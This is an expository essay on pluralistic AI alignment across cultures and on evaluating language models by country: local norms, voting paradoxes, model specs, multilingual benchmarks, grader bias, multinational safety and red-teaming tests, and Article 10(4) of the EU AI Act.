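Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that a single standard can suit every use, and argue that a system designed to please every audience ends up pleasing none. They reject the idea that people share a deep goal beneath their disagreements. They argue that societies hold together because norms, courts and legislatures keep conflicts under control even when the disagreements last. They therefore want AI systems to do what is appropriate in each setting. For example, swearing may be acceptable in a comedy-writing tool but not in a kindergarten teacher's tool, and standards also differ between communities.

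They attribute some of this blandness to missing information, since a chatbot usually does not know who is asking, where they are or why. It might tell the woman to "have an open and honest conversation" with her parents, which sounds neutral but assumes that a daughter can openly disagree with them. If it knew her region and her position in the family, it could suggest raising her doubts with an aunt first.

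Leibo and colleagues think developers can supply much of this context in the prompt, without retraining the model. They also warn that details such as race and gender can lead a model to discriminate. If a chatbot guessed from the woman's name that her family expected obedience, it would be replacing one regional assumption with another.

For the longer term, they propose that a company supply a base model and take responsibility for its fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers would then copy the model and adapt it to their own norms. A matchmaking app run by a religious community could treat parents' involvement as normal, while a counselling service for students could start from what the woman wants, and ideally she could choose between them.

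But she may not have that choice, because the only good model in her language might follow the majority's view, or her government might block other models. Local norms can also be unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people have considered slavery and discrimination appropriate, and that norms against discussing politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. They describe tolerating unpopular subgroups as a hard problem that personalised AI does not solve.

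Gabriel gives three reasons for not relying only on the principles of each society:

- Some practices are oppressive even when they have wide support, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.
- Societies with decent but different principles can still come into conflict with each other.
- Advanced AI may be hard to divide by country. The internet kept many of its original design principles even where governments tried to adapt it.

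Supporters of local norms can answer the first point by citing the safeguards in the base model. But those safeguards apply to every community that uses the model, so someone still has to choose rules for everyone. A ban on helping to force a marriage would be a universal standard, but without one, a community's version could help the parents force a marriage. Prabhakaran and colleagues also expect developers to build on human rights for specific contexts, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much the shared rules should cover.

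### Who speaks for a country

Local adaptation also requires someone to determine what the local norms are. A government has legal authority but may not have won a fair election. Religious leaders and campaign groups speak for only some of the population. The local experts a foreign company hires may have more in common with its staff than with a farmer in their own country.

The result of a vote on which norms an AI system should follow depends on who counts as a voter. Suppose three countries share a system and vote on whether it should normally advise people to accept their parents' choice of spouse. The largest has 80 million adults, of whom 60% say yes. The other two have 10 million each, of whom 20% say yes. The proposal passes if each adult has one vote, with 52 million of 100 million in favour, but fails by two to one if each country has one vote. Gabriel asks whether individuals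 or states should have the votes but does not settle the question.

Combining preferences can fail even when everyone agrees on who votes. Suppose three equally large groups rank the advice a chatbot could give the woman:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Negotiate | Refuse |
| 2 | Negotiate | Refuse | Accept |
| 3 | Refuse | Accept | Negotiate |

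Groups 1 and 3 prefer accepting to negotiating, groups 1 and 2 prefer negotiating to refusing, and groups 2 and 3 prefer refusing to accepting. Whatever the chatbot advises, two thirds of the people would prefer something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. Gabriel notes that, according to later theorems, every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates some mild, reasonable condition.

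Gabriel still sees a role for voting. People can vote on general principles after a public debate, instead of having a system add up their preferences on every question. Their endorsement also gives the principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone would not. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that a procedure's legitimacy may matter more than how accurately it combines preferences, because every decision about a shared system produces losers, who need a reason to stay involved.

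A thought experiment by Rawls offers a way to choose principles without voting. People choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be the daughter, the parents or the prospective husband would have a strong reason to rule out force, since being forced into a marriage is much worse than having a match fall through.

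Gabriel suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance would probably want AI to be safe and might want opportunities for human control. They might also insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Applied globally, this principle would mean that an AI system was not aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people. A chatbot that works best in rich countries would have difficulty meeting that standard, whatever it said about marriage. But the thought experiment is also open to regional bias, because someone has to imagine what the people behind the veil would choose, and a philosopher in London may imagine them valuing independence more than a philosopher in Lagos would.

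### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing a system to serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting it to one averaged set of values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default". Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment, and a system would reply to the woman differently under each. The invented survey below shows what people in two countries think she should do.

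| Advice | Country A, all adults | Country A, aged 18–25 | Country B, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the match | 55% | 30% | 3% |
| Ask for time to get to know him | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| Decline | 11% | 22% | 40% |
| Leave home | 4% | 8% | 15% |

**Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could find this range by surveying people and setting a minimum for support. If the minimum were 10%, a chatbot in country A would tell the woman about accepting, asking for time and declining. In country B, it would drop accepting and add leaving home.

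The range of views therefore includes its own regional assumption, because it depends on whom the developers survey. Popularity is also a poor way to select safe answers. If the woman's family is violent, leaving home may be the most important option, but in country A it would not reach the minimum. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can also count as reasonable because evidence supports it, which could allow that option to be included. They also warn of false balance, where a model presents a weak view as prominently as a strong one. Stating how much support each answer has could help, although telling the woman that 55% of adults would accept might add to the pressure on her.

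**Steerable pluralism** means that a model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. The woman could ask what her religion teaches about refusing a match, or how a feminist from her own country would see it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the model must represent the perspective faithfully, not just change its answer. Durmus and colleagues' model would fail this test because it exaggerated how conservative Russians are.

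Developers also have to decide which perspectives to allow and who may choose them. Steering gives the woman more control if she selects her own tradition, but it gives control to her parents if they set up the account, or to a ministry if it configures the service.

**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

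Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer and *g* is the reference group. *P<sub>M</sub>* is the probability that the model gives that answer, and *P<sub>H</sub>* is the proportion of people in the group who give it. If *g* is all adults in country A, the chatbot would tell the woman to accept in 55 conversations out of 100. If *g* is people aged 18 to 25, it would tell her to accept in 30. The formula gives no basis for choosing between the two groups, and with either one the advice she gets would depend on chance.

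Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before giving it to people. They acknowledge that a general chatbot has no obvious target population. They also present evidence that standard alignment methods may make models less distributionally pluralistic. This is a defect when simulating a survey, though some loss of randomness is welcome in a chatbot that gives advice.

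Several methods for producing a range of views already exist. The earlier Modular Pluralism system combines a general language model with models trained for particular communities, and uses a further model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to present several viewpoints by itself. This removes the need for a separate model for each community, but a community missing from the training data may still be missing from the answers.

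### When a system has to act

A system that has to act needs more than a range of answers. Suppose an AI assistant handles the woman's messages, and her mother writes to ask whether the two families can meet on Saturday. The assistant cannot send four different replies, but it can set out the options and let the woman decide, which is often the best defence of pluralism. If she then declines, the assistant can follow her family's conventions in wording the reply without adopting their view of what she should have chosen.

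Handing the decision back does not work when one rule has to cover everyone. A matchmaking site must either allow or forbid parents to publish an adult child's profile without the child's permission. A car has to merge, and a platform has to keep or remove a post. The human rights position gives the clearest answer on the profile, because publishing it without permission bypasses the person whose consent matters. None of the three positions gives a clear answer on the caste filter.

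Researchers have tried using AI to combine many views into one decision. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a small economic game and voted on ways to divide the money. An AI system learned to predict the votes and designed a policy that won a majority among new players. In another experiment, a language model drafted a statement of a group's shared position, then revised it using criticism from each member.

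Both methods find something that many people in a group can accept. They may be useful for a town that has to agree on rules for its own AI system. But a policy with majority support can still treat a minority badly, and the results depend on whom the researchers invite.

### Rules written by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. These documents make a company's alignment target easier to criticise. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing specs.

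OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) combines universal limits with adaptation to local norms. No deployment may enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or use the models to erode participation in civic processes. In products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.

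In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ruled out localisation that overrides any principle above the level of a "guideline", except where the law requires it. According to the February post, if the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why.

Suppose a country banned advice on leaving home without a parent's permission. ChatGPT could comply, but a woman who asked for such advice would learn that it had withheld something. That is much better than silent censorship, though it helps only if she can look elsewhere. OpenAI promises this disclosure for its own consumer products, so the promise does not necessarily cover a service that a government builds on the same model.

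OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version's five underlying values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also adds defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms.

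These two defaults can conflict in the woman's case. Supporting her agency means strengthening her ability to choose for herself, but the social norms around her may favour obedience. The word "relevant" does not specify whether the norms are those of her parents, her friends or her country. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of the new examples for having overdetermined answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. Disputes over local norms are among the cases where such examples would help least.

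Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it as an 84-page document, written primarily for Claude, in which Anthropic explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. A model that has learned the reason for a value may be able to apply that value to a custom that no rule mentions. But it still has to understand the custom, and its knowledge of customs comes from the same uneven training data as the rest of its knowledge.

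*Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company acknowledges in it that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A company that offered a separate model for one country would similarly have to decide which of its general rules should still apply.

### Feedback from people in several countries

Developers can also look for local values in the preferences of people who rate a model's answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people from different places, who discussed value-laden and cross-cultural topics with language models. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagreed with whom instead of averaging all the ratings.

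PRISM is more varied than most earlier feedback data, but all its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Its two nationally representative samples come from the United Kingdom and the United States. It can therefore show that people in different places want different answers, but not what most people in a country such as Pakistan would want a chatbot to tell the woman.

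Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses the lack of variety in the answers that raters choose between. If every candidate reply tells a woman to follow her heart, a rater who would advise patience with her parents cannot express that preference, however carefully the company recruited its raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the dataset, reports that existing ways of collecting preference data fail to capture some preferences. The paper treats the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and does not recommend that models adapt to every preference. Limits on personalisation still have to be set.

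Simulating the raters is cheaper. PERSONA, another dataset, contains synthetic prompts and feedback for 1,500 invented users. Simulation makes it easy to include any country, but if a language model invents the Pakistani users, their preferences will reflect what that model has learned about Pakistanis, including stereotypes. Such data can help test a method for handling disagreement, but it is weak evidence of what people in a particular country want.

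Even real raters may have less influence than one would expect from their numbers. Leibo and colleagues compare them to jurors, who are supposed to apply the law as the court explains it rather than follow their own preferences. Companies often give raters detailed instructions. A Kenyan rater who follows a Californian rulebook can correct a mistake about Kenyan emergency numbers but may have no chance to object to the view of family duty in the rulebook. To learn about contested values, a company has to ask raters what they think is right, separately from asking whether an answer follows its policy.

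### Models built for one country

Some governments would rather have their own model. A national model can draw on local texts, follow local law by default, and keep decisions about its behaviour within the country. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop a leading model and that most should adapt an existing one. It has an interest in that conclusion because it offers such adaptation through its OpenAI for Countries programme. The programme's pilot in Estonia is a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

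The Estonian pilot deals mostly with facts and conventions, where adaptation is least controversial. A model can follow an official curriculum without favoring a view of how Estonians should live. Values are harder to adapt, and building or fine-tuning a model in a country does not by itself change the model's values, as Agarwal and colleagues found with Indian models.

Better training data might fix that, but it would still matter who controls a successful national model, because a government that can make a model reflect national values can also make it reflect the government's own. Publishing the model's rules and disclosing legally required omissions, as OpenAI has promised to do in ChatGPT, would make such changes easier to detect. People could also avoid the changes more easily if they were allowed to use other models.

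A national model also has to serve people in the same country who disagree with each other. The woman, her parents and her friends may all use the same model, and its developers would still have to decide how much weight to give her parents' wishes.

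## Designing evaluations that show differences between countries

After a developer decides which norms a system should follow, someone has to test whether it follows them in every country where people use it. Developers often summarize the results in one number, which can hide a serious failure abroad. For example, a test might have 9,000 cases from the home country and 1,000 from other countries. If the system gets 97% of the home cases right but only 70% of the foreign ones, its pooled score is still 94.3% (8,730 + 700 = 9,430 correct out of 10,000).

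The foreign cases make up a tenth of the test but produce 300 of the 570 errors. But a developer who wants a higher pooled score has little reason to work on them, because one more point of accuracy at home raises the score as much as nine more points abroad. An update that cut foreign accuracy from 70% to 60% would still raise the pooled score if home accuracy went up by 1.2 points.

### Separate scores, the worst country and minimum standards

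Disaggregated evaluation reveals such failures by reporting results separately for each country, language or group. But a company choosing one system for several countries still needs a way to turn the separate scores into a decision. The invented results below show how much that decision depends on the method.

| | Home (9,000 cases) | Country B (500) | Country C (500) | Pooled score | Average of countries | Worst country |
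|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 97% | 72% | 68% | 94.3% | 79.0% | 68% |
| System 2 | 93% | 92% | 74% | 92.0% | 86.3% | 74% |
| System 3 | 86% | 82% | 80% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 80% |

System 1 has the best pooled score, System 2 has the best average across countries, and System 3 has the best score in its worst country. A buyer in country B needs only the scores for that country, where System 2 is best. Separate scores take more work to produce because each country needs enough test cases for a reliable result. A company could also pick out its good results from a table of 100 countries and advertise only those.

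Judging systems by their worst country rewards developers for improving results where they do least well. It also ranks System 3 first, although System 3 scores 7 points lower than System 2 at home and 10 points lower in country B, and only country C improves, by 6 points. With many countries, chance also has a large influence on the lowest score. If a system is right 90% of the time in each of 50 countries, and each country has 100 test cases, the lowest score will typically be about 83%. Repeating the test will probably put a different country last.

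Setting a minimum score for each country gives developers more freedom. If the minimum is 70%, Systems 2 and 3 both pass, and the company can choose System 2 for its better results elsewhere. But someone has to pick the number, and a developer gains nothing by exceeding it. The cheapest response to a failing score may be to withdraw from the country, which can leave people worse off if they have no other help. Where errors are dangerous, setting a minimum and publishing each country's score seems best, because it blocks the worst failures and lets people see which countries get better service.

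### How much a clean test proves

Some errors are so harmful that the minimum has to be very strict, such as giving a person in crisis a helpline number that does not work in their country. Testers may then see no failures at all, but that does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

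$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in n tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper limit is therefore about 1% after 300 tests with no failures, and 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the population the testers sampled. If they spread 300 clean tests over 50 countries, each country gets six, and six clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.) The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests, which would leave rates of up to 26% possible. The Brussels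 driving test may have had the same problem if some of its street segments shared one wrong map entry.

### Translated tests

The cheapest way to test a language model in another language is to translate an existing test. The questions are then the same in every language, so the scores are easy to compare. But the questions still reflect the country where they were written.

Annotators for *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) read 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They marked 28% of the sample as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, and most of those concerned the United States. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. One subject, on moral scenarios, explicitly asks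 for judgments by American moral standards, so a Hindi translation still tests whether a model knows those standards.

Singh and colleagues sometimes describe the whole 28% as requiring Western knowledge, which slightly overstates their result, because a minority of these questions concern other regions. They also found that the rankings of 14 models from 2024 changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the rest, averaging 7.3 position changes per language against 3.7. Some of this difference is probably because the sensitive set is less than half as large, which makes its rankings noisier, and because it contains mostly humanities and social science questions, while nearly half of the other set is science and mathematics. Their advice to report the two sets separately is still sound.

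A translated test can also carry assumptions from outside the West. In a safety test described below, some prompts came from a Japanese dataset, so the Telugu version included a question about a man in Yokohama.

### Locally written tests

Evaluations can instead use questions that people in each country wrote for their own use. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions from school exams, professional licensing exams and driving tests in 52 countries and 44 languages. GPT-4o, the best model tested, answered about 77% correctly.

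The successor, by Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, covers 91 languages and 86 countries. It sorts its questions into four types:

- **Region-agnostic** questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
- **Region-conditional** questions have different answers in different countries, such as the voting age.
- **Region-anchored** questions concern a particular place, but English reference works cover the answer well.
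- **Region-embedded** questions also concern a particular place, but the answer appears mainly in local sources. Examples include folk practices and regional dishes.

The table shows some of the results from November 2026. Each score is the percentage of correct answers to questions in their original languages, with every language weighted equally. Gemma 4 scored highest among the open-weight models, which anyone can download.

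| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |

Every model did worse on embedded facts than on anchored ones, by more than 14 points on average. The overall score does not show this gap, and a test that covered only famous events and people would make the models look better informed about a country than they are.

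However, the gap may partly result from how the questions were labelled. GPT-5.5 assigned the types, and in a sample its labels matched human ones 76% of the time. If it tends to label a fact "embedded" because it does not recognise the fact, the labelling partly explains the low scores on embedded questions, at least for GPT-5.5 and models that learned from similar text. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how widely available each fact is.

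The best model overall, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also came first in only 55 of the 91 languages. Another model led in the other 36, though the lead was statistically significant in only eight. A school using one of those eight languages would choose the wrong model if it relied on the global ranking. Scores by language can also hide differences between countries that share a language. Asking regional questions in Spanish instead of English helped the models more for Cuba and Bolivia than for Panama and Uruguay.

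### Separating language from local knowledge

A model may answer a question in Hausa incorrectly because it lacks the fact or because it processes the Hausa incorrectly. Romanou and colleagues therefore asked every question in English as well, and used the region-agnostic questions as a control. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 20% of regional questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Hausa, and does the same with 16% of mathematics questions. The mathematics questions don't require knowledge of Nigeria, so 16 of the 20 percentage points probably reflect weak Hausa in general. Only the other four suggest a specific difficulty retrieving regional facts in Hausa.

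In the real results, the remaining difference never exceeded 5.8 points, so most of these failures seem to come from the language. The four leading commercial models showed the opposite pattern overall, scoring 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English. The questions may lose local terms in translation, or the models may recall a fact more easily in the language they learned it in. Some of the English versions may also be wrong, because GPT-5.5 made the translations and nobody checked all of them.

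The models seem to lack other facts altogether. For 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. An error in the answer key would produce the same result, so local reviewers should check these questions before developers treat all of them as gaps in the models' knowledge.

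### Tests for India and Nepal

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, written by 261 Indian experts on subjects such as food, law and literature. Models write their answers instead of choosing from options. The experts listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid, and weighted each point.

For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room to measure progress but makes low initial scores inevitable. GPT-5 scored below 40% when IndQA came out, according to the news site Parameter, but this does not mean that it fails most questions Indians ask. The filter may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, which were not used to choose the questions. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages because each language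 has its own questions. Locally written tests lose this comparison, which translated tests allow. Testers who need both local questions and scores they can compare across languages can use a shared set of region-agnostic questions and a separate local set, and report the two scores side by side.

Local tests can also examine how a model explains something. In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions from Nepal's science and mathematics textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked each reply as a pass or fail on seven criteria, including whether its examples suited Nepal.

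| Model | All criteria | Suits Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 90.8% | 80.1% |

Kimi K2's overall score of 91% hides a score of 61% for suitable examples in grade 5 mathematics. All four models scored 100% for avoiding harmful content, which raises their averages but doesn't measure how well they suit teaching in Nepal. Kimi K2 comes from China, which borders Nepal, so a model from a neighbouring country is not necessarily locally relevant.

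Acharya and colleagues describe the 39% of answers that failed as containing alienating or confusing references, but under their marking rules, any generic example also failed, even if a Nepali child might follow it. The score of 0.6129 is what 19 passes out of 31 would give. If the sample was that small, the true rate could be from about 44% to 76%. Some questions also mentioned Nepali rupees or a region of Nepal, which may have helped the models. A pupil who types an arithmetic problem with no context gives the model no such hint. The researchers still have to repeat the test in Nepali.

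### Who should judge the answers

Who should judge a reply depends on the question. A lawyer from the target country can check a statement about its marriage law, and a nurse can check whether a clinic stocks a drug. No expert can settle a question about contested values in the same way, so testers can ask a varied group of residents whether the reply is acceptable. They should publish how the group divided, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

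Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model as the grader. If the grader has the same regional assumption as the system, it will count the resulting errors as correct. Suppose a chatbot gives users in Spain the American emergency number in 30 of 100 replies, and the grader accepts 20 of those 30. The chatbot's score for Spain is 90% instead of 70%. Reporting each country's score separately does not reveal the problem, because the score for Spain is itself wrong.

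IndQA gives its automated grader criteria written by experts, which reduces the risk that the grader will rely on its own assumptions. With such criteria, a grader can check whether a reply contains "112", Spain's emergency number, without having to supply the number itself. It is harder to write a criterion for whether a reply is respectful to a grandmother, so the grader's own assumptions can still affect that score.

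Simpler automatic methods have their own problems. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models with more than 2,400 pairs of English sentences about Nepali society. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, for example about caste or ethnicity, and the other counters it. When the models rated their agreement with both sentences, they favoured the stereotype in 36% to 43% of pairs, depending on the settings. When the models were given only the opening words of a stereotypical sentence and completed it, a program classified 74% to 75.5% of the completions as stereotypical.

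The program compared the words in each continuation with those in the two original sentences, so a continuation that condemned a stereotype could count as stereotypical because it repeated the same words. The published figures are also inconsistent. Pandey and Chhetri required a similarity of at least 0.7 for a continuation to count as stereotypical. If 74% of continuations had reached that threshold, the average similarity would be at least 0.52, but they report about 0.22. The agreement results are more trustworthy because they do not depend on this program. Both tests used models available in July 2025 and prompted them in English, which may understate bias that appears in Nepali.

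### Safety tests in ten languages

Governments have started to test whether models' safeguards work outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report on a joint test by a network of national AI safety institutes and similar offices. The participants came from Singapore, which led the work, and from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The test had four stages:

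1. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing tests, and native speakers checked them. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.
2. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. These covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.
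3. A third model graded each reply as acceptable or not.
4. People at the institutes graded the replies too, and their judgment decided the published score.

On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English result, and in one category English did worse than other languages. The models date from 2024, so these scores are poor evidence about newer models, but the problems with grading are still relevant.

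The automated grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Human and automated graders disagreed most often when a reply opened with a warning and then gave unsafe content, which the automated grader accepted. A shortage of training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Japanese has far more text online than Telugu. The human graders may also have differed in strictness. Each institute graded its own languages, usually with few people and little cross-checking, so a strict team in one country would produce more disagreement than a lenient team elsewhere. Bilingual graders from different institutes could mark the same replies to separate the two explanations.

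Canada's team found that the automated grader did not account for regional context and that the test itself had a similar fault. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the copyright on Eliot's work expired in Canada at the start of 2016. A model that refused to help would have passed the test by applying the wrong country's law. The team had also translated the prompts for Hong Kong but graded the replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so describing the target as "Cantonese" was not precise enough.

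Politeness also affects grading. Graders noted that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A grader that looks for an explicit refusal would miss many of these. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, trying several automated graders and sending borderline replies to people. The network has since run a joint exercise on AI agents, its third according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

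### Singapore's test for cultural bias

Singapore has also organised a test in which the participating countries defined the harm themselves. IMDA, a government agency, ran it with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's faults. In late 2024, 54 experts from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam looked for biased replies from four models, in English and in a regional language. They wrote as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models.

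Before the test, the experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India's group added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. A test that used only standard categories would have left out caste, much as Western moderation rules did.

Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that the experts had flagged as biased. Of the accepted cases, 69.4% were in regional languages. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but the report does not compare the cases with the number of attempts in each language, so the figure is not a failure rate. The experts may also have been quicker to notice bias in their own language. The annotators rejected about 40% of what local experts had flagged, so choosing local judges does not guarantee agreement.

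In a follow-up, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak private data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). *IndicSafe* (2026) uses prompts about harms specific to South Asia and measures how much safety judgments change across languages.

### Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act

These tests are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make attention to local conditions a legal duty for some systems. Article 10(4) covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, this data must take into account what is particular to the system's intended "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting". The duty applies only as far as the system's purpose requires, so a program that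 reads the same standard form everywhere may need little local data, while one that judges spoken interviews probably needs a lot.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III and August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the act containing Article 10. The wording of paragraph 4 did not change.

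Developers can comply fairly simply by training and testing a system on data that reflects its intended setting. Under *Recital 122*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, regulators should then presume that the system meets the relevant data requirement. Technical standards should give more detail, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) expects them before the new dates.

Article 10(4) does not define how large a geographical setting is, so a developer might treat the whole EU as one and pool Finland with Portugal. It also does not require separate scores or a minimum for each country. Because it concerns data, it deals mainly with performance gaps, but a hiring tool with excellent Portuguese data can still be designed around a goal that Portuguese applicants consider unfair. Article 10(2) could help with this because it requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the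 data measure. That should include asking whether a label such as "good candidate" means the same thing in both countries.

### Too many countries to test

Developers can object that testing thoroughly in every country takes too much work. Running 300 tests on each of ten topics in each of 195 countries would mean 585,000 tests. Grading them at three minutes each would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. IMDA agrees that no single organisation can test every language and culture, and describes human red teaming as very resource-intensive.

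Running the model costs little. In 2024, Romanou and colleagues spent a little over $1,000 running GPT-4o on all of the original *INCLUDE* benchmark, or about half a cent per question. Most of the money goes to writing good questions and judging the answers, so testers can save the most by using local people's time only for tasks that can't be done any other way.

Testers can divide the work using the four types in *INCLUDE-2.0*. Region-agnostic questions need testing once per language, not once per country. For region-conditional facts such as emergency numbers and voting ages, testers can compile a table of correct answers and have a program check every country. Embedded knowledge and contested values need local authors and judges, so testers have to take a sample.

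They can choose the sample by listing what the system might take for granted and picking places that differ on those points. Suppose a driving system might assume right-hand traffic, a default urban limit of 50 km/h and permission to turn at a red light. Each assumption either holds or fails in a given place, which makes eight combinations, but four places are enough to cover every pair:

| Place | Traffic | Default limit | Turn at a red light |
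|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 50 km/h | Allowed |
| 2 | Right | 30 km/h | Forbidden |
| 3 | Left | 50 km/h | Forbidden |
| 4 | Left | 30 km/h | Allowed |

With 300 tests in each place, this takes 1,200 tests, compared with 58,500 for 195 countries. It would reveal a fault that depends on any one of the assumptions or on two together, if the fault is common enough to appear in 300 tests. It could miss a fault that appears only when all three assumptions fail at once, in a place with left-hand traffic, a limit of 30 and no turning at red lights.

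The larger weakness is that testers can sample only the assumptions they have thought of. A team in California might list which side of the road people drive on but forget unpaved roads, or list religion but forget caste. Testers should therefore spend part of their budget on paying local people to use the system freely and report what goes wrong, as in Singapore's exercise.

A short check in every country is also practical, because common failures show up within a few tests. If a system fails 30% of the time somewhere, ten tests have a 97% chance of catching at least one failure. Ten tests in each of 195 countries come to 1,950 tests. The developer can then run hundreds more in countries where the short check found a problem or where an error could kill someone, and mark every other country as "barely tested" in the published results.
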